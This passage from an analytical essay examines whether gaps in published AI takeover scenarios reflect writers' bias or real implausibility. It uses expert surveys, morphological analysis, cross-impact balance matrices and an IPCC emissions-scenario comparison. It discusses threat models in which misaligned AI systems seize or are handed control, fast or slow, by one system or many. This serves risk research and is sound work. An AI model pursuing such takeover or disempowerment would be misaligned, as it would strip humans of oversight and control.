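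In a takeover survey, this effect would hide the sparse cells. For example, the catch-all might contain four unwritten scenarios, each of which would have a support of 1 if named, the same as each of the five listed scenarios. If the survey listed all nine, those four would get 44 percent in total. If they shared a single catch-all line with a support of 1.5, that line would get 23 percent and each listed scenario would get 15 percent. These figures are close to the means in the 2020 survey, but many other assumptions would also produce them, including that the catch-all really deserves about a quarter of the probability.

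A list can also make respondents' probabilities more even than they should be. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in 2005 that people tend to start from an equal split among the listed options and then adjust too little. An equal split among six options would give each 16.7 percent, and the named scenarios averaged 15 to 18 percent. The respondents did not all divide their probability equally, since nearly all of them gave 10 percent or less to something. But even a partial pull toward equality would bring the averages closer together, and the test result would then look like bias among writers even though it came from a habit of survey respondents.

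How a list divides the scenarios also affects the totals. The two parts of *What failure looks like*, both slow and multipolar, together got 34 percent, compared with 16 percent for "Superintelligence". But the list had two entries for slow takeovers and only one for fast ones. Fast takeovers would probably have received more if the survey had listed the outer and inner versions of "Superintelligence" separately.

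A much larger survey shows how much wording affects even specialists' estimates. In 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers and gave different groups differently worded questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers to one version, which asked for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5 percent and the mean 16.2 percent. Another version specified the cause as humans' inability to control advanced AI. That outcome is a special case of the first and so cannot be more likely, but the median answer was 10 percent and the mean 19.4 percent.

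Two scenarios in a survey may therefore get different probabilities because one was described more specifically than the other. This makes the 2020 result harder to interpret, because the survey's options ranged from a fairly definite takeover by one system to "some kind of war". Clarke, Carlier and Schuett also came to regret calling their first option "Superintelligence". Bostrom's book of that name contains many scenarios, and some respondents may have been judging the whole book.

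### A broader check with 24 risks

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a newer and larger study with 272 experts from 37 countries. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read a summary of one another's answers and reasons, and then may revise their own answers. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025.

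The experts rated 24 categories of AI risk. For each category they knew something about, they distributed 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, for the years 2025 to 2030. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming no new safety measures, the experts gave 18 of the 24 categories at least a 10 percent probability of catastrophic harm. The highest estimates were 21.5 percent for dangerous AI capabilities and 21 percent for weapons and cyberattacks. Assuming practical, affordable measures, their estimates ranged from about 5 to 12 percent across all categories.

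The categories come from *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), which makes a comparison with the literature possible. The repository collected 1,725 risks from 74 documents that classify the dangers of AI. The average document covers 8 of the 24 categories, so the average category appears in about a third of the documents. But risks from interactions between multiple AI systems appear in only 7 percent, and AI welfare (whether AI systems could suffer harm) appears in 3 percent.

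Coverage in the documents therefore varies much more than the experts' ratings do. Multi-agent risks, the category closest to multipolar takeovers, get about a fifth of the average coverage, but their rating with safety measures in place is at least 5 percent, which is at least about two-fifths of the highest rating. The 2020 survey shows a similar pattern. Forty percent of the participants claimed relevant knowledge of multi-agent risks, so experts in this category are not scarce.

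AI welfare cannot serve as a second example because the scale of harms did not include harm to AI systems, and participants said the question was hard to interpret. Saeri and colleagues warn against reading the low ratings as a judgment that the risk is unimportant. A survey can thus have the same omissions as the literature it is supposed to check.

The literature covers most broad groups of risks about equally, but large gaps appear when these groups are split into narrower categories. MIT CSAIL reported that five of the seven broad groups in the Repository's first version each appeared in 68 to 76 percent of the documents.

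Governance documents allow a rough comparison with the Delphi study's ranking of risks. The MIT AI Risk Repository team used a language model to check which of the 24 risk categories appear in a collection of AI laws and other governance documents. The five most frequent were security vulnerabilities, governance failure, lack of robustness, loss of privacy and lack of transparency. The five most severe risks in the Delphi study were dangerous capabilities, competitive dynamics, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralization and false information.

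The two lists share no categories. Two random sets of five out of 24 would have no overlap 27 percent of the time, so coverage and severity could be unrelated. But if documents mostly covered the most severe risks, the lists would probably share several categories. The sharpest contrast is power centralization, the concentration of AI's power and benefits in few hands. It was among the five categories covered by the fewest governance documents, but the experts rated it fourth for severity, and it came second when they picked their three greatest concerns. However, coverage in laws may reflect more than perceived danger. Lawmakers may write about privacy, for example, because they know how to regulate it.

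The even ratings also have other possible explanations. A participant who split 100 points equally among five levels of harm would put 20 percent on catastrophe, close to the highest ratings in the study. Participants rated only categories they knew, so 34 people rated environmental harm and up to 163 rated other categories. If specialists tend to worry about their own subject, each category would get high ratings from the people who specialize in it. When all the experts chose their concerns from the full list, the order changed. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth for severity.

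Risk categories are a poor substitute for takeover scenarios. The list has one category for AI pursuing its own goals, which covers nearly every cell in the scenario space, and no category separates fast takeovers from slow ones. A single story can also involve several categories. Production Web includes competition between firms, interacting AI systems, misaligned goals and a gradual loss of human control. Most importantly, a catastrophe in this study need not be a takeover. A cyberattack that cost $200 billion would count even if humans ordered it and stayed in charge. The study supports the general idea that attention and expert concern can differ, but it gives no probability for any sparse cell.

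### Who answers, and what they have read

The 2020 respondents were hardly independent of the people who wrote the stories. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett invited researchers from the Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed; the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded; and Open Philanthropy, the funder at the center of the other main school of takeover stories. Respondents may have been rating their own or their colleagues' stories.

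One weakness of the survey is that the experts have read the same stories, which should make their probabilities resemble the literature. If good-story bias had been the main influence on the survey, "Superintelligence" would probably have come out well ahead, since respondents had heard the most about it. It did not, so this weakness makes the result slightly more favorable to the social explanation. The same weakness would undermine a survey whose results matched the literature, because the match could come from the reading.

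The survey could only compare famous scenarios with one another, because its five scenarios were chosen as the most prominent in earlier discussions. Respondents could assign probability to a fast, multipolar takeover or a takeover by a narrow system only through the catch-all option. The survey also asked them to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, which is sensible for accuracy but leaves out people new to a scenario.

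Exposure to an argument can change people's estimates. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience at a Harvard event in March 2026 about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that contains the story of Sable. Soares, its co-author, spoke for about 13 minutes and then answered questions and counterarguments from Kestin and the audience. The median answer to a question much like the one in the 2023 survey rose from the 40 to 60 percent range before the event to the 60 to 80 percent range afterward.

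The change was largest among newcomers. Of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, none raised their estimates and two lowered them. Experts who know the stories well may no longer react to them much, but they could have reacted as the newcomers did when they first heard them. Some newcomers may also have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even though the survey was anonymous.

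The audience's answers also show how strongly self-selection can affect a survey. Their median before the event was about 50 percent, ten times the median of the AI researchers in 2023. Kestin and Soares attribute much of this difference to who chose to attend a talk with such a title. However, their question also told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, and AI had advanced since the 2023 survey. The researchers also disagreed widely with one another. On another question in the 2023 survey, 38 percent gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

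The 2020 survey is partly protected against this kind of selection because its question is conditional, which removes the effect of respondents' overall level of worry. A sample full of worried people will overstate the chance of a catastrophe, but it need not misjudge which catastrophe is most likely. The answers could still be biased toward particular scenarios if people entered the field because one story convinced them. It is also unknown how the 60 researchers who did not reply would have answered.

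Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, which discusses the fuller results, reports that respondents slightly favored scenarios from their own field. People in policy were more concerned about war and misuse, and people in technical work were more concerned about misaligned systems. The difference was roughly 10 versus 15 percent. A panel with a different mix of professions would have given somewhat different averages, but probably not a tenfold gap between scenarios.

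### Later surveys and outside forecasters

No survey since 2021 appears to have repeated the 2020 question with a broader list of takeover scenarios. The closest is probably by Kyle Kilian, Christopher Ventura and Mark Bailey (2023), who asked experts about the likelihood and impact of separate features of AI futures, such as how fast capabilities grow and whether there is one powerful system or many. Asking about features avoids naming famous stories, but the probabilities of separate features do not determine the probability of a combination. If experts put 50 percent on fast capability growth and 50 percent on there being many powerful systems, the probability of both could be anything from 0 to 50 percent.

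The field has also changed since the 2020 survey, which predates ChatGPT by more than two years. Its respondents had not read *AI 2027*, the story of Sable or the paper on gradual disempowerment. A new survey would show whether experts' beliefs have moved toward the scenarios published since then. Researchers could also ask language models the same question, but the models' training data also includes these stories.

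Forecasters from outside AI might help, because they have no stake in the field's favorite stories and some have predicted accurately before. They often disagree with specialists about extreme risks. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting contest, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. Superforecasters, people with exceptional records on shorter-term questions, gave a median of 0.38 percent. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists may be less well calibrated than forecasters, meaning that their probabilities may match how often events happen less closely. They chose specialists anyway, because telling 24 technical risks apart takes knowledge that most forecasters lack.

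This disagreement is about the overall level of risk, but the test depends only on how people divide that risk among scenarios. A forecaster who puts the risk at 0.38 percent and an expert who puts it at 3 percent could still agree that half of all takeovers would be fast. If forecasters who had never read the stories divided the probability as the experts did, shared reading would be a less likely explanation for the experts' answers. If they divided it differently, the cause could be either the experts' reading or their better understanding. Neither group has a track record on this question, because no AI takeover has occurred.

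Forecasters do better on questions that will have an answer within a few years, such as whether one company will pull far ahead of the others or whether capabilities will jump within a few months. These questions involve the same variables as the takeover scenarios, so a forecaster's accuracy on them is a reason to trust or distrust their view of the scenarios. The answers cannot settle how likely each scenario is, however. If several companies stay close together for a year, a multipolar takeover becomes more likely, but we still don't know what would happen once AI systems started to act against humans.

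### A survey aimed at the gaps

A better survey would ask explicitly about the sparse cells. It could have respondents list the takeovers they consider most likely before they see any options, and then ask for conditional probabilities. To measure how the listed options affect the answers, it could show half of the respondents a fast, multipolar takeover as a separate option and leave it in the catch-all for the other half. The descriptions should be about equally long and specific, and should not include the titles of famous books.

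Suppose the catch-all gets 25 percent in the half without the extra option. In the other half, the new option gets 12 percent and the catch-all falls only to 22. Most of the 12 points would then have come from the other named scenarios, as in the fault-tree experiment. The sparse cell's likely share would be between the 3 points the catch-all lost and the 12 points the new option gained. That range is wide, but if a famous scenario with twenty times as many stories got 15 percent, even a share of 3 percent for the sparse cell would imply that writers favor the famous scenario by 4 to 1 relative to the experts' probabilities.

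Respondents should also say which takeover stories they have read and whether they have written any. If people who have read few stories give the sparse cells much more probability than people in the same profession who have read many, familiarity with the stories is a plausible reason for the difference. If both groups give a cell almost no probability even when the survey lists it separately, the lack of stories about it needs no social explanation.

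## Listing every combination of variables and checking which are consistent

A survey can only cover takeover scenarios that somebody has thought to list. Another approach is to list every combination of the variables and examine them all, including those nobody has written about. If the assumptions behind a missing scenario contradict one another, plausibility explains the gap. If they are consistent, the scenario could still be unlikely, but contradiction doesn't explain its absence.

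### Morphological analysis

The simplest version of this approach is morphological analysis, which Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, presents as a way to study problems that are hard to put into numbers. It has four steps:

1. Choose the variables that matter most.
2. List the possible values of each variable.
3. Form every combination that takes one value from each variable.
4. Compare the values two at a time, and strike out every combination that contains a contradictory pair.

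Checking pairs of values takes much less work than checking every combination. Seven variables with six values each make 279,936 combinations but only 756 pairs of values, and a single contradictory pair rules out 7,776 combinations. According to Ritchey, this check can remove 90 or even 99 percent of the combinations. If the same is true of takeover scenarios, most cells in a large scenario space would be empty even if writers had no preferences.

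As with counting stories, the result depends heavily on which variables are chosen. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes six kinds of AI catastrophe, including sudden and gradual loss of control, using seven variables: intent, competency, entity, polarity, linearity, reach and order. At most one or two of these variables overlap with takeoff speed, number of systems and type of misalignment.

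The last step depends on what counts as a contradiction. *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey 2015) distinguishes logical, empirical and normative conflicts. In a study of Sweden's bomb shelters, for example, building shelters "only in the largest cities" logically contradicted giving everyone the same quality of shelter. An empirical conflict rests on knowledge of the world, such as the fact that nobody can yet prevent an earthquake. A normative conflict is a pair of conditions that someone considers undesirable, and a test of plausibility should ignore these conflicts.

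Logical contradictions would be the best evidence for the plausibility explanation, because they don't depend on anyone's forecast. A takeover by a non-agentic system comes close to a logical contradiction. But Ritchey notes that these usually make up only a small share of the conflicts in a model. Most objections to a takeover scenario are empirical, and informed people can disagree about them.

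Analysts can also easily rule out too many combinations. Ritchey advises comparing two variables only if they constrain each other directly. If they are linked only through a third variable, comparing them with each other as well counts the same objection twice and can remove possible combinations.

Researchers who look for signs of extraterrestrial technology have often assumed that a technological civilization would keep growing until it expanded into space. In *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) used the method to question this assumption. They combined different economies, political systems, societies and technologies a thousand years from now, removed the inconsistent combinations, and merged similar scenarios. Of the ten that remained, only one involved growth rapid enough to lead to interstellar expansion. This shows that the common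 assumption was one of several coherent possibilities, but not that such growth has a one-in-ten chance, since they explicitly assign no likelihood to any of the scenarios.

### What slow and fast takeovers assume

To apply the method to AI takeovers, an analyst has to know which assumptions depend on each other. In 2021 the researcher Sammy Martin went back to the seven well-known takeover stories to find out what each one takes for granted. Martin compared four characteristics:

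- Crucial decisions: the particular choices that people have to get wrong, such as releasing a dangerous system.
- Competitive pressure: how strongly profit or rivalry pushes people to keep deploying AI despite the danger.
- Takeover capability: how capable AI has to be to seize control.
- Hackability: how well short-term fixes can keep AI systems behaving as people want.

In a fast takeover, people have no time to respond, so the writer doesn't need to explain why they kept deploying AI. But the AI starts with almost nothing and has to defeat everyone, which takes extraordinary ability. In a slow takeover, people live with misaligned AI for years and may see it cause accidents, so the scenario needs strong competitive pressure to explain why they keep deploying it. But the AI can be less capable, because people have already given it factories, money and drones. In part 1 of *What failure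 looks like*, it doesn't need to be able to seize power at all, because people gradually hand over control.

The main dispute about slow takeovers is whether the pressure would be strong enough. Martin offers two analogies that support opposite answers. If AI is like nuclear weapons, deploying it through a series of worsening disasters would be as unrealistic as a history in which the superpowers used the bomb in every war of the 1950s. If it is like fossil fuels, holding back would be as unrealistic as a history in which the world stopped burning them in the 1960s, after the first plausible evidence of climate change. The nuclear analogy fits best if a smaller disaster has already happened, the harm follows quickly and everyone knows beforehand that deployment would be catastrophic, but few of the slow stories meet all these conditions.

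The danger is greatest when hackability is intermediate, meaning that short-term fixes work well enough to build confidence but fail once the systems are more capable. If fixes always work, there is no slow takeover, and if they never work, repeated accidents will probably persuade people to stop. An analyst who gave hackability only two values, easy and hard, would leave out the most dangerous case.

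### A scenario space with 16 cells

A small example can use four variables with two values each: takeoff speed (slow or fast), competitive pressure (weak or strong), the capability AI needs for a takeover (low or high), and visible accidents before the takeover, which serve as warning signs (few or many). These make 16 cells. Based on Martin's descriptions, the seven stories fall roughly as follows.

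| Takeoff | Pressure | Capability needed | Warning signs | Stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | Weak | High | Few | Brain in a box (both versions) |
| Fast | Strong | Low | Few | Flash economy |
| Slow | Strong | Low | Few | *What failure looks like*, part 1 |
| Slow | Strong | Low | Many | *What failure looks like*, part 2; *Another (outer) alignment failure story*; Production Web |
| Slow | Strong | High | Few or many | Soft takeoff |

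Soft takeoff could have few or many warning signs. If it counts for one cell, 11 of the 16 cells are empty.

Three pairs of values look contradictory. A slow takeoff conflicts with weak pressure, because nothing explains why deployment continues. A fast takeoff conflicts with many warning signs, because there is no time for them, and with a low capability requirement, because the AI starts from a weak position. Removing every combination that contains one of these pairs leaves six.

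Ruling out the last of the three pairs also removes the flash economy, an existing story that seems coherent. Speed affects how much capability a takeover needs mainly through how much the AI already controls when it acts. The systems in the flash economy multiply within months, but they build their own infrastructure before they take over. Ruling out every fast takeover that needs little capability is the kind of overreach Ritchey warns about.

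### Cross-impact balance

A pair check removes any combination that contains a contradictory pair, however well everything else fits, but several mild conflicts have no effect. Cross-impact balance instead adds up the influences that variables have on each other. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) sets out the method's mathematics and mentions uses in energy policy, innovation and carbon emission scenarios.

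Experts score how much each value of one variable promotes or hinders each value of every other variable, usually from −3 to +3. These scores form the cross-impact matrix. Each score has a direction, unlike a pair check, so takeoff speed can affect competitive pressure differently from how competitive pressure affects takeoff speed.

To check a scenario, the analyst adds up the scores that each value receives from the values chosen for the other variables. The total is its impact sum. A scenario is consistent if every chosen value has an impact sum at least as high as its alternatives:

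sum over *i* of *C*<sub>ij</sub>(*z*<sub>i</sub>, *z*<sub>j</sub>) ≥ sum over *i* of *C*<sub>ij</sub>(*z*<sub>i</sub>, *l*), for every variable *j* and every value *l* of that variable

Here *z*<sub>i</sub> is the value chosen for variable *i*, and *C*<sub>ij</sub>(*z*<sub>i</sub>, *l*) is the score for its influence on value *l* of variable *j*.

Weimer-Jehle's example is a group of five people who influence one another's opinions. Each can agree, disagree or be indifferent, which makes 243 combinations, but only two are consistent. In both, two members of the group, Tom and Ray, hold the same opinion, although neither influences the other directly. The method can thus reveal connections that nobody entered in the matrix.

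The scores below for Martin's dependencies are illustrative, since Martin gave no numbers. They represent how strongly one assumption requires another in a story that ends in a takeover. In reality, many accidents might weaken the pressure to deploy AI, but a takeover story with many accidents needs strong pressure to explain why people kept deploying it.

| Assumption | Effect on takeoff | Effect on pressure | Effect on capability needed | Effect on warning signs |
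|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | – | Strong +2 | Low +2 | 0 |
| Fast takeoff | – | 0 | High +2 | Few +2 |
| Weak pressure | Fast +2 | – | High +1 | 0 |
| Strong pressure | 0 | – | Low +1 | 0 |
| Few warning signs | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Many warning signs | Slow +2 | Strong +2 | High +1 | – |

"Strong +2" means strong pressure gets +2 and weak pressure gets −2, and the other entries work the same way. The capability needed has no row because it depends on the other three variables but does not affect them in this example. Many warning signs raise the capability needed because people will be on their guard.

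### One empty cell that fails and one that passes

The first combination to check is a slow takeoff, weak pressure to deploy AI, a low capability requirement and many warning signs. In such a story, AI causes one public accident after another for years. Nobody has much to gain by continuing, but people keep deploying it until a system with fairly limited capabilities takes over.

| Variable | Chosen value | Its impact sum | Impact sum of the alternative | Result |
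|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | Slow | 0 | 0 | Passes |
| Pressure | Weak | −4 | +4 | Fails |
| Capability needed | Low | 0 | 0 | Passes |
| Warning signs | Many | 0 | 0 | Passes |

The cell fails because the slow takeoff and the warning signs both favor strong pressure. Weimer-Jehle describes a repair procedure, called succession, that switches each failing value to the one with the highest impact sum and then checks again. Here it changes the pressure to strong, which gives the cell with three published stories. A writer who noticed the problem might make the same change and end up with something like Production Web. The plausibility explanation predicts that writers will move from sparse cells to dense ones in this way.

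The second cell combines a fast takeoff, strong pressure, a high capability requirement and few warning signs. For example, several companies are racing each other when one system suddenly becomes capable enough to defeat everyone.

| Variable | Chosen value | Its impact sum | Impact sum of the alternative | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | Fast | 0 | 0 | Passes |
| Pressure | Strong | 0 | 0 | Passes |
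| Capability needed | High | +1 | −1 | Passes |
| Warning signs | Few | +2 | −2 | Passes |

This cell passes the consistency check, so something else must explain why it was empty in 2021. Most likely, a story that filled it would nearly duplicate a brain-in-a-box story. Martin notes that a race could explain why someone built the system in such a story, even though the race plays no part in the takeover itself. *AI 2027* may have filled the cell since then, depending on how many of its events count as warning signs.

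Four of the 16 cells pass: this cell, the brain-in-a-box cell, and the two slow cells with a low capability requirement and strong pressure. Three of the five cells with stories pass, compared with one of the 11 without. If consistency were unrelated to which cells have stories, three or more of those five would pass only about 6 percent of the time.

That is weaker evidence for the plausibility explanation than it would be if the scores were independent of the stories. Martin worked out the dependencies by studying these same seven stories, so the matrix will tend to favor the cells they came from.

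Even so, the flash economy and soft takeoff both fail on the capability needed. Each relies on something the four variables leave out. In soft takeoff, the winning system has to defeat rival AI systems as well as humans. Soft takeoff passes if a fifth variable records whether such rivals exist and their presence gives a high capability requirement +3. The flash economy passes if the effect of a fast takeoff on the capability needed is scored 1 instead of 2. A cell can therefore fail because the scenario is incoherent, the analyst omitted a variable, or one score was slightly off.

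### Martin's four new scenarios

Martin also used the characteristics to generate new scenarios by changing the assumptions of the old ones. There were four:

- Soft takeoff by a narrow AI: one system is not much more capable than its rivals, but it has a single trick, such as exceptional skill at manipulation or hacking, that is enough to take over.
- Compounding disasters: early AI failures cause heavy damage, for example when autonomous weapons attack cities. The disasters pile up until systems of modest ability can take control.
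- Automated war: countries give AI systems control of drones and factories. The systems pursue their operators' goals but misjudge one another and their own chances of winning, and fight wars that nobody can call off.
- Failed Production Web: AI systems run by competing businesses defraud one another and eventually fight, and the war kills humans as a side effect.

These scenarios were easy to write, and each took about a paragraph, which suggests that some combinations had no stories only because nobody had tried to write them. The first scenario is the most informative because it belongs to a neglected group, takeovers by agentic but narrow systems.

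A paragraph is a weak test of consistency, though, because contradictions often appear only in the details. The compounding disasters scenario assumes that short-term fixes hardly work, but its description then allows that they might work well and that the damage is too great for anyone to attempt them. The narrow-AI scenario needs an unprotected weakness in human society that one trick can exploit, and a longer story would have to describe it. Martin's own rule of thumb is that a scenario is less plausible the more decisions have to go wrong.

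Martin does not list combinations that were tried and abandoned either, so we can't calculate a success rate from the four successes. All four scenarios are also slow variations on slow stories, and none fills the cell for fast, multipolar, inner-misaligned takeovers. In the 16-cell example, they all combine strong pressure with a low capability requirement, and those cells already had stories. Martin showed that an insider can easily find new stories close to the old ones, but the more distant cells remain untested.

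### A survey with 15 million combinations

*Examining The Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence* (Kilian, Ventura and Bailey, 2022) applied morphological analysis to AI futures on a much larger scale. It used 14 variables, including takeoff speed, who develops advanced AI, the main technical risk and the strength of international governance. Each variable has three or four values, which gives 15,116,544 combinations. The ratings came from the expert survey mentioned earlier, which collected 79 sets of answers about likelihood and 42 about impact.

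Respondents gave a fast takeoff the highest impact of any value, 88 out of 100, but a likelihood of only 45. They rated the likelihood of two kinds of moderate takeoff at 55 each and of a slow takeoff at 33. Development by leading companies in several countries got 66 for likelihood, and development confined to one laboratory or government program got 38. Kilian and colleagues concluded that researchers were starting to find flaws in the standard story of a sudden takeover by one system. The 2020 survey of safety researchers found roughly the same thing, but Kilian's respondents were rating AI futures in general, most of which need not end in a takeover.

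The next step combined the values in pairs, but it didn't really check whether they were consistent. Each pair's combined likelihood was the average of its two separate ratings, which can't show whether the two values contradict each other. For example, an international arms race was rated 67 and strong international governance 43, so together they would get 55. But two things can't be more likely to happen together than the less likely one is to happen at all. If the ratings were probabilities and the events were independent, the joint probability would be 29 percent, and it would be lower still if an arms race undermines governance.

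Kilian and colleagues did remove inconsistent pairs, but their example is a value paired with itself, and they kept 1,120 pairs. The values in their list make only 981 pairs across different variables, so the check can hardly have struck out many for being implausible. An algorithm then sorted the pairs into four groups with similar ratings, and the team developed each group into a future:

- Balancing Act: AI progresses slowly in a world of isolated nations, and misuse is the main danger.
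- Accelerating Change: powerful companies in several countries develop AI faster than institutions can adapt.
- Shadow Intelligent Networks: many limited AI systems communicate with one another, and together they become hard to control.
- Emergence: a secretive project in an arms race produces a sudden jump in capabilities, and the AI seeks power.

Emergence most resembles brain in a box, and it came out as the least likely of the four and the highest in impact. Accelerating Change contains combinations that Kilian and colleagues call unusual, such as fairly good safety standards in a tense geopolitical climate. This suggests that structured methods can find combinations that writers overlook. But the algorithm grouped values with similar ratings, which does not show that the values are consistent with one another.

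One result is relevant to the gap for fast, multipolar takeovers. When Kilian and colleagues grouped values whose ratings were correlated, fast takeoff was grouped with centralized development, and multipolar development with slower progress. The published stories follow the same pattern. This could reflect a real connection, but the stories may also have influenced the ratings. The team recruited respondents from AI safety organizations, existential risk conferences and online alignment forums, so many of them must have known the stories.

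### Consistency and probability

Even a perfect consistency check would not show how likely a takeover is. In the 16-cell example, brain in a box and part 1 of *What failure looks like* both pass. The first requires an AI that can defeat the world without having gained power beforehand, and the second requires years of strong competitive pressure. If the first condition had a 1 percent chance and the second a 50 percent chance, both scenarios would still pass.

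Weimer-Jehle defines the weight of a consistent scenario as the number of starting combinations that the succession procedure leads to it. If ties leave a value unchanged, the empty cell that passed has a weight of 6 and brain in a box has a weight of 2. This does not make the first takeover three times as likely, because each of the 16 starting combinations counts equally and the weights can change with the repair rule.

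Koessler and Schuett (2023), in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, describe another kind of cross-impact analysis, in which experts estimate the probability of each event on its own and given each of the others. They recommend that AI companies try to get probabilities instead of scores. Probabilities would suit the takeover question better, but Koessler and Schuett found no empirical studies of whether cross-impact analysis is accurate. They also caution that the simulations it usually relies on focus on the most likely outcomes and may neglect extreme ones, which would include a takeover.

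The methods described here also judge assumptions two at a time, but some contradictions involve three. A slow takeoff with weak competitive pressure is strange if accidents keep happening. If nothing seems wrong, companies need no special reason to keep using AI that works. Slow takeoff, weak pressure and many warning signs conflict only when all three are combined, and the matrix can only penalize pairs. It therefore also rejects the version with few warning signs, in which people in a fairly uncompetitive world drift into dependence on AI without noticing. That cell is also empty, and the method is probably wrong to reject it.

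### Shocks and missing variables

Cross-impact balance looks for stable combinations, but a takeover might happen while the world is between stable states. *From transient shocks to unexpected outcomes* (Ross, 2026) simulates the energy transition over time with random shocks. In runs with one especially strong shock, the model was in an inconsistent state in 43 percent of the periods, partly because Ross limited how far it could adjust within each period. A society hit by a war or a financial crash could similarly spend a year in an unstable combination, which may be long enough for an AI to take over.

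Ross also treated the scores as uncertain. In 500 runs with randomly varied scores and further shocks, 2.8 percent ended in high emissions, compared with zero or nearly zero in the other kinds of run. Ross says this is not a validated probability, since it depends on the chosen size of the shocks and the uncertainty. But it shows that a matrix made from best guesses can miss an outcome that appears once the guesses are allowed to be wrong. Ross also cites the criticism that consistency rules can admit very few scenarios, or none, and that the resulting estimates of risk may be too low.

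Varying the scores does not correct for missing variables, a problem Ross leaves aside. The 16-cell example has no variable for the number of AI systems, so it cannot separate brain in a box from a fast takeover by a thousand cooperating systems. It also has none for whether people still try to keep control, which is central to gradual disempowerment. A missing variable leaves no empty cells to show the gap, so the grid can look fully explored while a whole class of takeovers is missing. Haqq-Misra and colleagues deliberately excluded futures in which humanity has died out, so their ten scenarios include none.

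Familiar stories can affect the scores as well as the choice of variables. An expert who has read twenty accounts of a single superintelligence may give "fast takeoff leads to one winner" a +3 without much thought. A language model filling in the matrix would have the same problem.

A fairer test would recruit economists, historians of technology and security specialists who have read few takeover stories. Given definitions of the variables, they would score how the variables influence one another without knowing which cells are empty. Several groups would each produce a matrix, and the analysts could vary the scores within the range of disagreement. An empty cell that fails in almost every version probably describes an implausible takeover, unless a missing variable would make it consistent. If an empty cell passes in most versions, it is worth trying to write a full story about it.

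## How the same question was tested on climate emissions scenarios

Climate researchers have run a consistency check on a well-known set of scenarios, and enough time has passed to compare the results with what has happened since. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, published 40 scenarios of 21st-century greenhouse gas emissions. Climate modelers needed them because future warming depends on how much people emit. The IPCC called all 40 equally valid and gave none a probability.

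The scenarios belong to four families, each with its own storyline about how the world develops. In A1, economies grow quickly and poor countries catch up with rich ones. In A2, regions develop separately and unevenly. B1 and B2 are the greener counterparts of A1 and A2. The A1 family splits by energy source into coal (A1C), oil and gas (A1G), mostly non-fossil energy (A1T) and a balance of all of these (A1B).

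The scenario writers argued that nobody can freely combine the forces that drive emissions, such as population and income, because these forces influence one another. On this view, the scenarios cluster because only some combinations are plausible. But the 40 scenarios are not 40 independent pieces of evidence for this view. Six modeling teams produced them, and 26 used agreed figures for population and economic output, so the IPCC itself warned that those 26 were not independent within a scenario family.

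### Who chose the scenarios

In *Why six baseline scenarios?*, Girod (2006) investigated how the set of six scenarios came about by interviewing 11 people, most of whom had helped write the scenarios, and reading the archive of comments that governments and experts had submitted on the drafts.

The writing team developed the storylines with help from two planners at the oil company Shell, then picked one "marker" scenario to represent each family. The team wanted an even number of scenarios so that nobody could mistake the middle one for a forecast. It decided early not to name the scenarios, partly because it expected governments to have trouble agreeing on the names. Girod thinks this misled readers, who would have seen at once that B1 relies on environmental policies if it had been called "sustainability".

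In March 2000, government delegates met in Katmandu to approve the summary, and they changed it.

| | Final draft | Published summary |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest set that users should work with | A1B, A2, B1, B2 | A1B, A2, B1, B2, A1T and A1FI |
| Fossil-fuel scenarios in the A1 family | A1C (coal) and A1G (oil and gas) | A1FI (the two combined) |
| How strongly the emissions would heat the planet | A short section | Nothing |

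The United States wanted A1T in the recommended set to show that technology alone could bring emissions down. Saudi Arabia got the two fossil-fuel groups merged. One of Girod's interviewees said that oil-producing countries disliked the high-emission scenarios, but in its written comments Saudi Arabia objected instead that two scenarios represented fossil fuels and only one represented the alternatives. Only these two governments threatened to reject the report, and Girod concludes that this gave their requests more weight.

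This is stronger evidence of outside influence than any available for AI takeover scenarios, because the drafts, comments and final text all survive. But the delegates changed which scenarios the summary highlighted and left the 40 scenarios themselves unchanged. The draft's recommended set included neither A1C nor A1G, so the published set gave a fossil-intensive A1 world more prominence than the draft did, though less than including both would have.

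An earlier decision had a larger effect. Before the writing began, governments told the writers to leave out any new climate policy, because some countries insisted that nobody had yet agreed on targets for cutting emissions. The lack of scenarios with new climate policies was therefore not evidence of how likely such policies were, and many countries have since adopted them.

Girod also looked for scientific reasons why the IPCC used one baseline, meaning a scenario without new climate policy, in 1990 but six in both 1992 and 2000. No finding from those years explained the increase, and the 75 baselines Girod collected from other studies covered a narrower range of some key trends. The future was no more uncertain in 2000 than in 1990. Some of this evidence comes from interviewees' memories several years later, and Girod acknowledges that only one or a few of them described some of the less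 direct influences.

### Scoring the storylines

*Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* (Schweizer and Kriegler, 2012) applies cross-impact balance to the IPCC scenarios. This method scores how each assumption promotes or hinders the others. Schweizer and Kriegler ranked the published storylines and a very large number of other combinations of the same elements by internal consistency, which showed whether the published set left out any consistent combinations.

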